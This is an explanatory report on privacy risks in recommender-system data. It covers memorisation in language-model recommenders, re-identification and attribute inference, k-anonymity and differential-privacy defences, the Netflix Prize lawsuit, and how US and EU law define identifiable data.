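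Two later tests support this doubt. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used automatically optimised prompts. On the two smallest Llama models, it recovered up to 26% of film titles but under 0.1% of user details and ratings, compared with 6 to 13% in the first study. In the second test, He and colleagues gave three models all but the last film in each person's history and asked for the missing one. The models got it right for 0.03 to 0.22% of users. Neither test included GPT-4o, so it may remember more.

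Even a perfect copy of MovieLens-1M would reveal nothing new, because the dataset is already public. A language model that a company has trained on its customers' private histories is a more serious concern, and two 2026 studies examined models trained on histories in this way.

Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, trained a model on about 20 million reading sessions from the Japanese news site Nikkei Online. Given one headline, the model writes the headline a reader would probably choose next. It was more likely to reproduce headlines that had appeared often in training, and it overused some of them. It gave one slightly garbled headline in response to 25,840 of the 193,815 prompts, or about 13%.

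In *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that language-model recommenders rely heavily on item-to-item transitions in their training data. For example, if customers who bought a football often bought a football shirt next, the model suggests the shirt to others who buy the ball. A recommender not based on a language model relied less on these transitions.

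Both models memorised what many people did, which reveals little about any individual. An unusual sequence from a single reader would reveal more, but it appears in the data only once and is less likely to be memorised. A leak is still possible because some rare sequences might be stored, and neither study tested whether a person's history could be extracted. There seems to be no published case from 2026 of anyone extracting one from a generative recommender.

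### Dwork's argument about population patterns

The main objection to calling attribute inference a privacy breach is that it also works on people who were never in the data, as in Shokri and colleagues' pregnancy example. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, argues that this isn't a breach caused by the dataset.

In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth give the example of a medical study that shows smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes may then raise his premiums. The study has harmed him, but the harm would have been the same if he hadn't taken part, so in their view the study did not leak his information. Researchers can fairly promise that taking part makes almost no difference to what others can learn about him.

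Dwork had shown earlier that no useful release can make a stronger promise. If somebody knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, publishing that average reveals her height, even if she was not among the women measured.

One test that follows from this argument is to compare how often the attack succeeds on people in the training data with how often it succeeds on similar people outside it. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, the 2017 paper that Fredrikson co-wrote, defines the attack's advantage as the difference between these two rates. Suppose an attacker uses a model to guess gender and guesses correctly for 830 of 1,000 members and 800 of 1,000 non-members, while always guessing "man" would be correct for 720 in each group. Of the 110 extra correct guesses about members, 80 come from a pattern that applies to both groups, and only 30 come from the members'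 presence in the training data.

The film studies provide only the non-member half of this comparison, because they tested their classifiers on people whose records had not been used in training. By Dwork's standard, a classifier that predicts these people's gender with 80% accuracy reveals a fact about film audiences, not about the people who supplied its training data.

This standard leads to a different conclusion when a company publishes the ratings themselves. To guess Ana's gender, an attacker needs the classifier and her ratings. If she has posted her ratings on IMDb, the attacker can get them there, and her presence in a released file makes little difference. But if she has never posted them, the attacker may find them by linking her to user 7041 in the file. The pattern still comes from the population, but the attacker could not have applied it to her if the company had left her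 out.

The test also has to measure more than the average risk. A gap of three points over all members could mean a tiny risk for everyone or a large one for a few people with unusual histories. In *RecPS*, a small share of users were much more exposed than the rest, which suggests that the second is more likely.

Dwork's critics can reply that people care about being labelled, regardless of which dataset made it possible. Bhagat and colleagues' attack, for example, labels users who withheld their gender by learning from others who disclosed theirs. The only way those users can prevent this through their own profiles is to rate nothing. The harm is real, but hiding every pattern to prevent it would also rule out collaborative filtering.

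## Coarsening, noise and differential privacy applied to ratings

Practical defences against re-identification are meant to hide each person while keeping the patterns that recommenders need. Some coarsen or split people's records, and others add noise to the data or to what a company computes from it.

### k-anonymity when any film may be known

Sweeney's k-anonymity fails for ratings because an attacker may know a person's rating of any of the films. Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, worked out how quickly k-anonymity fails as the number of columns an attacker might know grows.

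Suppose the publisher coarsens each column until it shows only whether a person is in the upper or lower half. With d columns there are 2^d combinations. If N people spread evenly over them, the average combination holds λ = N/2^d people, and the chance that an occupied combination holds at least two people is very nearly 1 − λ/(e^λ − 1). For 300 million people, that chance is 99.9% with 25 columns, 13% with 30 and 0.4% with 35. As in the bit-counting argument, each halved column supplies one bit, and singling out one American takes about 28.

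Columns in real data are related to each other, which makes it slightly easier for a publisher to hide individuals. In Aggarwal's simulated data, more people still shared their coarsened record with someone else when the data formed several clusters, but with more than 45 columns almost nobody did.

One simulation had 10,000 shoppers and 100 products. To disguise the purchases, invented buyers were added to each product until half of all customers seemed to have bought it. When shoppers bought 20 products on average, this made about 60% of the listed purchases false. Still, the share of customers with a double, meaning another customer the attacker could not tell apart from them, fell quickly once an attacker might know 15 to 20 products. Only about 1.2% of the cells in the Netflix file are filled, so the same treatment would make about 98% of its ratings false.

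Aggarwal also showed that merging each person's record with the most similar one destroys most of the information that distinguishes people when the data has many unrelated columns. As the number of such columns grows, a person's nearest neighbour becomes almost as distant as the farthest. This result assumes that tastes have no structure, but collaborative filtering works only because they do, so later researchers had some reason to keep trying to merge similar records.

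### Splitting, averaging and sharing records

A relaxation called k^m-anonymity assumes that the attacker knows at most m items about a person, and requires every combination of m items to match at least k records. Gonçalves, Gomes and Aguiar (2015), in *Privacy in Data Publishing for Tailored Recommendation Scenarios*, applied the loosest version, with k and m both 2, to the Netflix ratings. The method they used cut records into pieces averaging 1.2 ratings each, which removed nearly all the information about which films the same person liked.

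They proposed a milder treatment that gives each person several pseudonymous IDs. It puts a person's rarest films under different IDs and groups the other films with the rare ones they most resemble, without changing any rating. They tested it against a version of the Netflix attack in which the attacker knew 20 to 25 ratings but not their dates. The table shows the prediction error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error, in stars) and the average number of new ratings an attack revealed, counting failed attacks as zero.

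| Version of the Netflix file | Records | Prediction error | New ratings revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 480,189 | 0.921 | 216 |
| Moderate splitting | 3.1 million | 0.978 | 46 |
| Heaviest splitting | 9.1 million | 0.985 | 24 |
| k^m-anonymity | 82.7 million | 1.054 | 0.003 |

Predicting each film's average rating for everybody gives an error of 1.053. Predictions from the k^m-anonymous file were slightly less accurate than this baseline, which uses no personal data. The heaviest splitting kept about half of the original file's advantage over the baseline. The trade-off between privacy and accuracy was much better on a MovieLens release with 10 million ratings, where the number of new ratings revealed fell from 128 to 2.5 and the error hardly changed.

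The test probably overstates how well splitting records protects people, because it counted only the first piece the attacker found. An attacker who knows 20 of a person's ratings could keep searching for the other pieces. Dates would make this easier, because people often rate several films in one evening, so pieces that share many evenings probably belong to the same person. A publisher who splits records would have to remove the dates too, and some recommenders need them.

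Sakuma and Osame (2017), in *Recommendation with k-anonymized Ratings*, put similar MovieLens users into groups of at least k and gave every member the group's average ratings. If only one member had rated a film, everyone in the group got that rating. When the recommender made suggestions for the group as a whole, the error was always higher than with the original ratings, and it rose with group size.

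When a user also supplied some of their own ratings, predictions were unexpectedly better than with the original data for every k from 2 to 15. Averaging fills in blanks, which gives the recommender more ratings for calculating how similar two films are. The gain may partly reflect the simple recommender used, which gives the similarity between two films the same weight even when very few people have rated both, and a better recommender might have shown no gain.

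Supplying one's own ratings also weakens the protection, because the recommender can work out which group the user belongs to and subtract their contribution, leaving the others hidden among k − 1 people. Averaging has another weakness, whichever recommender is used. If Ana Ruiz is in a group of five and an obscure film appears in its record, there is a one in five chance that she rated it, even if only one customer in 10,000 did.

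Larger groups reduce this problem. In *BLC* (Checco, Bianchi and Leith, 2015), thousands of people share one ID. Each user's device picks the group with the closest tastes and sends ratings under the group's name. On MovieLens, eight groups gave an error of 0.872, compared with 0.856 to 0.877 for four conventional methods. A further step on the user's device lowered the error to 0.845 without revealing that person's ratings. This is good evidence that tastes have enough structure for grouping to work.

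The privacy figures are less convincing. Checco and colleagues report a 22% chance of guessing a MovieLens user's group, but that assumes an attacker with no auxiliary data, and someone who knew a few of the films Ana had rated would do better. The chance of guessing a group is also a poor measure of privacy, because putting everyone in one group would make the guess certain and reveal nothing. Their other measure is more useful. In groups with more than about a tenth of all users, no film had been rated by more than 30% of the members, so an attacker who placed Ana in such a group would still have real doubt about whether she had rated any particular film.

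### Changing a few ratings or publishing a sample

Changing the star values barely helps, because the list of films a person rated can identify them even without the stars. Gonçalves and colleagues call such methods "almost useless" for this reason. Replacing whole ratings works better, but replacing only a few achieves almost nothing. Suppose a publisher replaces 10% of each person's ratings with random ones, which is far more than Netflix seems to have changed. If an attacker knows eight films a person rated, there is a 96% chance that at least six are still in that person's record. Six correct films out of eight, without dates, were enough to identify 84% of Netflix subscribers.

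If half of the ratings are swapped, the chance that at least six of an attacker's eight known ratings remain correct falls to 14%. But an attacker who knew 16 ratings would again have about eight correct ones, and the recommender would have to learn from a file in which half the ratings were false.

Publishing a sample protects the people left out but not the people included, whose whole records are public. Sampling may even make them easier to pick out within the file. If 40 customers fit what an attacker knows about Ana, a one-in-eight sample will contain only about five of them. The attacker will still have some doubt about whether her record is in the sample, as was the case with Netflix.

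### Differential privacy and noisy film counts

Grouping and swapping depend on guesses about what an attacker knows. Differential privacy avoids such guesses by limiting how much one person's data can affect a release. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data, M a procedure that includes some randomness, and S any set of possible results. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such D, D′ and S,

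Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it. If someone thought there was a 1% chance that the person was in the data, seeing the result could raise that to about 2.7% at most.

The term δ allows for rare failures and has to be tiny. For example, publishing a random one-in-eight sample of raw records satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/8, although it completely exposes everyone in the sample.

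Suppose a company wants to publish how many people rated each film. It caps each person at 100 ratings, so adding or removing someone changes at most 100 counts, each by one. It then adds random noise x to every count, with the probability of x proportional to e^(−|x|/100). Shifting one count by 1 changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most e^(1/100). Over 100 counts, these factors multiply to at most e, which is the limit for differential privacy with ε = 1.

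This noise averages 100 in size, which is an error of 0.1% for a film with 100,000 ratings. For a film with 50 ratings, the error is on average twice the true count, and the published figure is below zero about 30% of the time. About 48% of the films in the Netflix file had fewer than 500 ratings, so the noise would average more than a fifth of their counts. The cap of 100 ratings per subscriber would also discard more than half of the data, since the average subscriber had rated 209 films.

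Recommenders also use counts of how many people rated both films in a pair, and these are much harder to protect. Somebody with 100 ratings contributes to 4,950 pairs, so the same method would add noise averaging 4,950 to each count. Gaussian noise with a δ of one in a million would reduce the average to about 300. But two films of average popularity in the Netflix file would share only about 67 raters if people chose independently. The real overlap is probably higher, though for most pairs the noise would still be larger than the count, and only popular films would keep reliable connections.

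In return, the release contains no rows for a linkage attack to match, and the limit on privacy loss holds even if the attacker knows everything about everyone else. *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026) also notes that later analysis of the released numbers causes no further privacy loss. New releases do add to it. If a shop published fresh related-items lists every day at ε = 0.1, simply adding the daily values would give ε = 36.5 after a year.

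### The Netflix Prize methods with noise

A company can use much less noise if it protects single ratings instead of each person's full set of ratings. Changing one rating alters only one film's count, so at ε = 1 the noise in the example above would average 1 in size instead of 100.

In *Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (2009), McSherry and Mironov adapted several of the leading Netflix Prize methods to provide differential privacy. They split each method into two parts. The learning part computes statistics from everyone's ratings and adds noise to them. The prediction part combines those statistics with one person's own ratings, which need no noise because only that person sees the result.

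The private versions still predicted ratings better than Cinematch, the Netflix program that contestants had to beat, which had an error of 0.9514 on the contest's test data. This showed that a recommender can learn from many people's ratings without exact numbers about any one of them.

The guarantee limits what anybody can learn about whether Ana rated a particular film, but not about whether she is a customer. Protecting all her ratings at once would need far more noise, as Mironov and McSherry note. If ε were 0.1 for each rating, the ε for the average subscriber's 209 ratings together would be 20.9, which is practically no limit.

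Giving contestants only noisy statistics would also have changed the contest. Netflix would have had to compute the statistics itself, and a team whose idea required different ones would have had to ask for another release.

### Protecting a table, a model or a list

A differentially private recommender can add noise to the ratings table, during training or to the lists it produces, and where it adds the noise determines which attacks it can stop.

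Publishing the ratings table itself is the hardest case for differential privacy. The standard method, randomised response, flips each yes-or-no answer with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). The average MovieLens-1M user has rated 166 of 3,706 films. At ε = 1, flipping "rated" and "not rated" would leave about 121 of the real films in that person's record and add about 950 false ones. At ε = 3, there would be about 158 real films and 168 false ones. At either setting, the privacy guarantee applies to each film separately, not to the user's whole record.

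Müllner, Kowald and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy*, report a much smaller loss on the same dataset. They kept each rating with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and otherwise replaced it with a random rating of a film the person hadn't rated. They then trained a recommender on the altered data and tried to guess users' gender from it. Always guessing "man" gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

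| ε as stated | Ratings replaced | Rise in prediction error | Balanced accuracy of gender guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | 0% | 74.3% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.9% | 74.4% |
| 1 | 27% | 5.3% | 72.7% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 10.4% | 71.8% |

Replacing nearly half of the ratings made recommendations clearly worse but barely affected the gender guesses. This is expected, because the remaining ratings still reflect the general tastes of men and women.

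The stated values of ε are also too low for the amount of noise, as they were in Chi and colleagues' test against membership inference. At ε = 0.1, a film that Ana rated has a 52% chance of appearing in her altered record, and a film she didn't rate has about a 2% chance. Differential privacy at ε = 0.1 would allow these chances to differ by a factor of only about 1.1, but they differ by a factor of more than 20. The formula that gives the 52% chance is for a question with two possible answers, but here the replacement is drawn from thousands of films.

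Müllner and colleagues found that gender guesses were less accurate when they applied the noise only to the 70% of each person's ratings that were most typical of their gender than when they applied it to all the ratings. However, the publisher has to know everyone's gender to do this, and the other 30% of the ratings stay unchanged. For the average user that is about 50 ratings, far more than a linkage attack needs, so this defence helps against attribute inference but not against re-identification.

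Adding noise during training reduces accuracy less than adding it to each rating, because the noise is applied to the combined effect of many ratings. In the usual method, the program calculates how each training example would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, averages the changes over a batch and adds random noise to the average. Shrinking the largest changes limits how much an unusual example can affect the model.

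Parsarad and Wagner, in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, tested differential privacy on four kinds of recommender. At ε of about 1, a neural recommender lost less than 10% of its ranking quality. Two methods based on matrix factorisation lost more, especially for people with niche tastes. The fourth, which tries to regenerate each person's whole history, did worst. Noise also slowed training. One pass through a set of Yelp reviews took the neural recommender 28 seconds without noise and 21 minutes with it.

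People with niche tastes are the easiest to identify, so they most need privacy protection, but it also worsens their recommendations the most. This loss is hard to avoid because a model can only serve an unusual taste well if it learns from the few people who share it.

Adding noise during training protects against membership inference and reconstruction of training records. It doesn't hide the user history that the system reads to make recommendations, so an attacker who intercepts those recommendations can still learn about that history.

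The remaining option is to train the model normally and add noise to each list of recommendations. The privacy loss then grows with every request, and Parsarad and Wagner warn that the noise needed to offset that loss can make the lists unusable.

### Synthetic interaction data

Researchers often need a table with rows, which noisy statistics don't provide. To produce one, a publisher can measure many statistics with differential privacy, fit a model to them and use the model to generate synthetic people. The synthetic table has the same privacy guarantee as the statistics, because processing them further doesn't weaken it.

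*Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs* (2025) applies differential privacy to browsing interests. The Topics API is a browser feature that gives advertisers a short list of a person's broad interests. Researchers wanted to study how easily advertisers could use those lists to recognise people, but releasing real lists would have exposed the people they describe. The team measured how people's lists change over time, added noise to the measurements and used them to generate artificial histories. They report that the re-identification risk in the artificial data closely matches the risk in the real data, so outsiders can study the attack without endangering anyone.

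This is easier for broad interests than for films, because a browser has far fewer topics than Netflix had titles. Synthetic film ratings would depend on the same noisy pair counts. They could reproduce the main patterns among popular films but would lose most of the long tail, where good recommendations are hardest to make.

Synthetic data without a privacy guarantee can still leak information about real people. A generator that fits its training data too closely may copy a real history or produce a row with the same five obscure films as Ana's. Under Narayanan and Shmatikov's definition, finding a record similar enough to hers is de-anonymisation, even if the record belongs to nobody. An attacker can also treat such a row as evidence that she was in the training data. Differential privacy limits this risk because the generator must be nearly as likely to produce such a row if the publisher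 leaves her data out.

Realistic synthetic data does not prevent attribute inference, because it preserves the links between films and gender that a classifier can learn from.

### How little a large epsilon guarantees

Companies and researchers often choose a large ε to keep their recommendations accurate. *Privacy Preserving Recommender Systems Balancing Personalization with Privacy* (2026) gives 2 to 10 as the typical tolerable range for machine learning. Its tests used 5,000 invented shoppers, so they can't show how much real customers would lose.

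The main objection is that the upper end of this range rules out almost nothing. The privacy guarantee depends on e^ε, so the bound at ε = 10 is about 8,000 times looser than at ε = 1. For membership inference, ε is an upper limit on ln(TPR/FPR), the score that He and colleagues use in *RecPS*. The table shows what each ε permits when δ is negligible, including the corresponding limit on the members an attack misses.

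| ε | Largest change in probability | A 1% suspicion can rise to | Members an attack may find at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 times | 17% | 20% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% | 99.99% |

At ε = 5 or more, the guarantee is compatible with an almost perfect attack.

Defenders of large ε values can answer that these are worst-case limits, which assume an attacker who knows everything except whether one person took part. Real attackers know less, and the noise can defeat them even when the formal limit is too loose to rule out their success. Parsarad and Wagner cite research in which noisy training protected people better than several newer defences, even at high ε.

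That is a reasonable argument for using the noise, but the protection then depends on experience with known attacks, as with any other defence. A company that relies on ε = 10 ought to test its model with the strongest attacks available and measure the risk to its most exposed customers as well as the average risk.

A value of ε also means little unless the reader knows whether it covers one rating or all of a person's ratings. The noisy training described above normally limits the effect of one training example, which in a recommender is usually a single rating or click. If ε is 1 for each rating, the guarantee for a person with 166 ratings can be as weak as ε = 166.

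## The Netflix lawsuit, privacy law and later releases

On 17 December 2009, four Netflix subscribers filed a class action, Doe v. Netflix, in a federal court in California. They alleged that the company had "perpetrated the largest voluntary privacy breach to date" by publishing the 2006 ratings file, according to the law firm Proskauer's note on the case, *Netflix sued for largest voluntary privacy breach to date* (2009).

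The plaintiffs' main claim was under the Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA), which Congress passed in 1988 after a newspaper printed a list of 146 films that the Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork and his family had rented. The law bars companies that rent or deliver videos from knowingly disclosing "personally identifiable information" about a customer without consent, and a customer who wins a case can get at least $2,500. If a court had awarded that minimum to all 480,189 people in the Netflix file, the total would have been about $1.2 billion, compared with the contest's $1 million prize.

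The plaintiffs also sued for unjust enrichment and public disclosure of private facts, as Courthouse News reported. One of them, a lesbian mother from Ohio, sued as Jane Doe. The complaint described the ratings as "a permanent public record on the Internet", and the file was still available in 2018, when the MIT students who compared it with Amazon reviews downloaded their copy.

### The cancelled second contest

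On 6 August 2009, Netflix announced a second contest, this time using customers' demographic data as well as their viewing data. In a 2009 blog post for Princeton CITP, *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder*, the law professor Paul Ohm predicted that researchers would use sex, ZIP code and age to link many people to the new records. He also warned of a class action under the Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA).

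The extra fields would have helped an attacker narrow down the candidates. Suppose, for example, that a ZIP code has 9,000 residents, half of them women, spread evenly over 80 ages. Someone who knows a woman's ZIP code and age has about 56 candidates. Knowing one film she has rated, if 1% of people have rated it, would reduce the expected number to 0.6, so that film could have been enough to identify her.

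The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, was also worried, and its staff contacted Netflix on 13 October 2009, two months before the lawsuit. According to the letter closing the inquiry (Mithal, 2010), the FTC's main concerns were that outsiders might re-identify customers and that Netflix's earlier promises to customers might put it in breach of section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

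Netflix agreed to suspend the contest. It also told FTC staff that it would give any future dataset only to researchers who signed a contract limiting its use, add safeguards against re-identification, and talk to the agency before releasing anything.

Mithal dates the research on the attack to after the end of the first contest, but Narayanan and Shmatikov had published a draft two weeks after the data came out, as they point out in their 2010 open letter to Netflix. Netflix had therefore known about the problem, or could have known, for nearly three years when it announced a sequel with richer data.

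Netflix dropped the sequel on 12 March 2010, the date of the FTC's letter. Hunt (2010), Netflix's chief product officer, wrote in *Netflix Prize Update* that the company had settled the lawsuit and reached an understanding with the FTC, and that both agreements set "certain parameters" for its future research. International Business Times reported in *Netflix competition hit with privacy concerns* that the settlement amount was undisclosed. The Associated Press attributed the cancellation to the lawsuit in *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010), but the FTC had objected first.

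Narayanan and Shmatikov called the cancellation "a sad day". They had assumed that any second release would either include only customers who opted in or use a method that protected privacy. An opt-in release would also have solved the legal problem, because the VPPA allows disclosure of even identifiable data with a customer's informed written consent. But it would have given contestants a less representative set of customers.

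### What no court decided

The parties settled less than three months after the complaint, so no court ruled on whether the release broke the law. The main open question was whether a row of ratings under an arbitrary number "identifies a person", as the VPPA requires. Netflix could have argued that the row identified nobody until an outsider combined it with auxiliary data. The plaintiffs could have replied that many outsiders had such data, and that a published paper showed how little of it they needed.

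No court decided whether Netflix had acted "knowingly". In 2006 Netflix told contestants that subscribers probably couldn't find even their own records, which may have been an honest mistake. That would have been much harder to argue for its planned second contest, because researchers had by then re-identified some subscribers in the first dataset.

The law also covers information that a person "requested or obtained" a particular video. A rating doesn't quite show this, because people can rate films they saw elsewhere. But the two acquaintances whose records Narayanan and Shmatikov found had rated hundreds of films, and a court might well have treated such a list as a viewing history.

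Netflix's potential liability also depended on who could sue. It faced the $1.2 billion if everyone in the file had a claim, but only $5,000, for the two probable matches from IMDb, if claims were limited to people who had actually been identified. When the FTC closed its inquiry, Mithal wrote that this was not a finding either way on whether Netflix had violated the law.

### How US courts now read "personally identifiable"

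Most VPPA cases since then have been about tracking code. Many websites install a pixel, a piece of invisible code that sends a company such as Facebook data on what each visitor does. If the site shows videos, the data may include the video's title and a number that stands for the viewer. Courts have had to decide whether that number identifies anyone, which is close to the question the Netflix settlement left open.

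In *Detrina Solomon v. Flipps Media, Inc.* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, reviewed the earlier decisions before reaching its own.

| Appeals court and case | What the company sent with the video's title | Recipient | Personally identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Circuit, Yershov (2016) | GPS position and device number | Adobe | Plausibly yes |
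| Third Circuit, Nickelodeon (2016) | Internet address, browser and device details | Google | No |
| Ninth Circuit, Eichenberger (2017) | Serial number of a streaming device | Adobe | No |
| Second Circuit, Solomon (2025) | Facebook ID | Facebook | No |

The First Circuit asks whether the disclosure is "reasonably and foreseeably likely to reveal" what someone watched. It compared the device number to a football player's shirt number, which identifies him to anyone with a programme. Adobe allegedly had the information needed to match the device number to a person. The other three courts ask whether an ordinary person could use the information to identify the viewer.

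In Solomon, a streaming service sent Facebook a viewer's Facebook ID and the title of the video. Anyone who types that ID after "facebook.com/" will see that person's profile. The judges still thought that an ordinary person couldn't identify a viewer "with little or no extra effort", because the ID and title were unlabelled and mixed into about 29 lines of code.

The judges mainly argued that a company's liability should not depend on how skilled the recipient is at identifying people. Because the law penalises "knowingly" disclosing information, they considered what the company sent and not what Facebook could do with it. They also noted that Congress left the definition of personally identifiable information unchanged when it amended the Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA) in 2013, although witnesses had asked for the law to cover IP addresses.

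Herrera, Cormier and colleagues (2025) replied with a good counterexample in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, the viewer's request for Supreme Court review. Under the ordinary-person test, the video clerk who leaked Bork's rentals could have avoided liability by writing the list in a simple code or a foreign language that the reporter could read. The Second Circuit's reasoning does not obviously answer this, because the clerk would have known exactly what the reporter would learn. The viewer had proposed a narrower rule that would cover this case, under which a company is liable if it knows that the recipient can identify the customer.

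The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025. In *Golden v. NBCUniversal Media* (2026), the Second Circuit dismissed nearly identical claims about the website of the television programme *Today*, because a panel of judges normally can't overrule an earlier panel's decision. However, LexBlog reports that courts applying the test to nearly identical allegations have reached different results.

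The Supreme Court has another VPPA case before it, *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026), about whether somebody who signed up only for a newsletter counts as a "consumer" of a video company. The justices heard it in October, and reporters disagreed about which way they were leaning, as the titles of Ford's (2026) *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory* and Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* show. Bloomberg Government's *Splintered Video Privacy Rulings Won't Be Fixed by Supreme Court* explains that neither outcome is likely to settle what counts as identifiable. In March 2026 the Court declined to hear a case that raised that question directly.

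Netflix would probably win Doe v. Netflix today under the ordinary-person test. The Ninth Circuit ruled that data isn't personally identifiable if it identifies someone only when combined with other data the recipient has, and a linkage attack always needs other data. The plaintiffs would have a better chance in the First Circuit, especially over a release like the cancelled sequel, since Narayanan and Shmatikov had made the danger foreseeable. But the First Circuit also accepted that some links depend on too much "unforeseeable detective work" for the data to be personally identifiable.

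A court might distinguish Netflix from the pixel cases because a pixel sends data to one company, while Netflix published its file to everybody, including subscribers' colleagues. Ana Ruiz's colleague is an ordinary person, and what he knows about her comes from conversation. Netflix could still have replied that in 2008 he would have needed a specially written program to do the matching, but that reply is weaker now that AI agents can do it from a general instruction.

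### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person but does not cover anonymous information. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the company or by anyone else, including singling them out. Cost, time and the available technology all affect which means are reasonably likely.

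Unlike the American test, this one is not limited to what an ordinary person could do. The means to consider include combining the data with outside sources and singling people out, as the Netflix attack does. The GDPR also treats pseudonymised data as personal data if somebody keeps the information needed to restore the names.

Whether a dataset is anonymous depends partly on the cost of re-identifying people and the technology available, so a dataset can stop being anonymous even if nobody changes it. In 2008, an attack that took a specialist weeks may have been unlikely to be used against an average subscriber. That is much harder to argue when each attempt costs a few dollars.

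The test leaves open whose means matter when several organisations hold the same data. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the auditors Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The commenters complained that nobody had told them, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed. A lower court then annulled the supervisor's decision.

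The judges sided partly with each party, according to the press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). Pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone, because the coding may effectively prevent a recipient such as Deloitte from identifying anybody. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments. It knew who they were at that point, so whether Deloitte could identify them was irrelevant to that duty. The court sent the case back to the lower court. The ruling interpreted the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

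Under the judgment, the answer for a published ratings file can differ between the company and a student who downloads it. The company can identify people easily because, even if it destroys the table that links user numbers to accounts, it still has the original ratings and can match every row to them. A student with no outside information might be unable to identify anyone.

The ruling is therefore more useful to a company that gives data to one known recipient than to one that publishes it online. The SRB could identify Deloitte as the recipient and say what information Deloitte had, but a company can't do that for everyone who will ever download a public file.

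### The IQVIA fine

The French regulator, the CNIL, soon faced a company relying on the SRB judgment, IQVIA Operations France, which it fined €5 million on 26 May 2026 in decision SAN-2026-008. The company studies treatments, partly for drug makers, using two warehouses of health data. The CNIL had authorised one, which takes data from about 14,000 pharmacies, in 2018 and the other in 2021, according to its *Health data* (2026). The data covers several tens of millions of people, according to ActuIA's *The CNIL Fines IQVIA €5 Million*.

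Ravia and Hammer (2026) report in *CNIL Fines IQVIA EUR 5 Million Over Health Data* that IQVIA cited the SRB judgment in its defence. The CNIL fined the company anyway. According to ActuIA's summary of the decision, pseudonymised data is still personal data for whoever holds the key, which fits the part of the SRB judgment that was unhelpful to IQVIA.

The CNIL imposed the fine mainly because IQVIA had not followed the safeguards required for its health data warehouses. Charles Russell Speechlys' *First Sanction Against a Health Data Warehouse Controller* calls it the regulator's first penalty for breaching the terms of a warehouse authorisation. The fine isn't evidence that anybody re-identified a patient. Stephenson Harwood's *Anonymisation through the eyes of the French Data Protection Authority* (2026) reads it as a warning about how much it can cost to misjudge whether data is anonymous.

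### When a trained model is anonymous

A company might publish a trained recommender but keep the ratings private. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024, which covers trained models. The board rejected the view that a model is always anonymous because it contains only numbers.

A model counts as anonymous under the EDPB's opinion if two risks are insignificant, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. The first is that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, and the second is that someone obtains such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The EDPB expects regulators to look at the developer's documentation and at how the model held up against attacks, including membership inference, attribute inference,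 model inversion and reconstruction.

A recommender based on matrix factorisation would have trouble qualifying as anonymous if the company published all of it, because it includes a list of numbers for each customer. Publishing only the lists for films would be much safer, but the company would still need to test the model, since the lists for rarely rated films may depend heavily on a few people.

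"Insignificant" has no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether a membership test that finds 3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate would be too successful. The opinion may also require more than Dwork's standard, since a regulator may want to know why a model makes it easy to guess someone's gender, even if the guesses rest only on population patterns.

### Proposals to change the definition

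In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

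The Commission presented this as a clarification based on the court's rulings. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS urged legislators not to adopt it, arguing that it went beyond those rulings and would narrow the concept of personal data. The change can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of member states agree.

The change would do little for companies that publish ratings, because they can identify their own customers and the file would still be personal data in their hands. It would matter more to people who download the file. A start-up that trained a recommender on the ratings and could not identify anyone in them could treat the file as anonymous and pass it on. The customers' protection would then depend almost entirely on what the original publisher did.

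### What recent datasets remove and keep

Three recent releases show what publishers do in practice.

| | MovieLens, ratings to 2023 | Yambda (2025) | Xiaohongshu (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200,948 | 1 million | Users of a social platform |
| Removed or changed | Names and all demographic fields | Names, track titles and calendar dates | Account numbers (hashed), device and location data, true times |
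| Kept | Stars, exact times, tags in users' own words | Order and spacing of plays, share of each track played | Time spent on posts, saves, comment reading |
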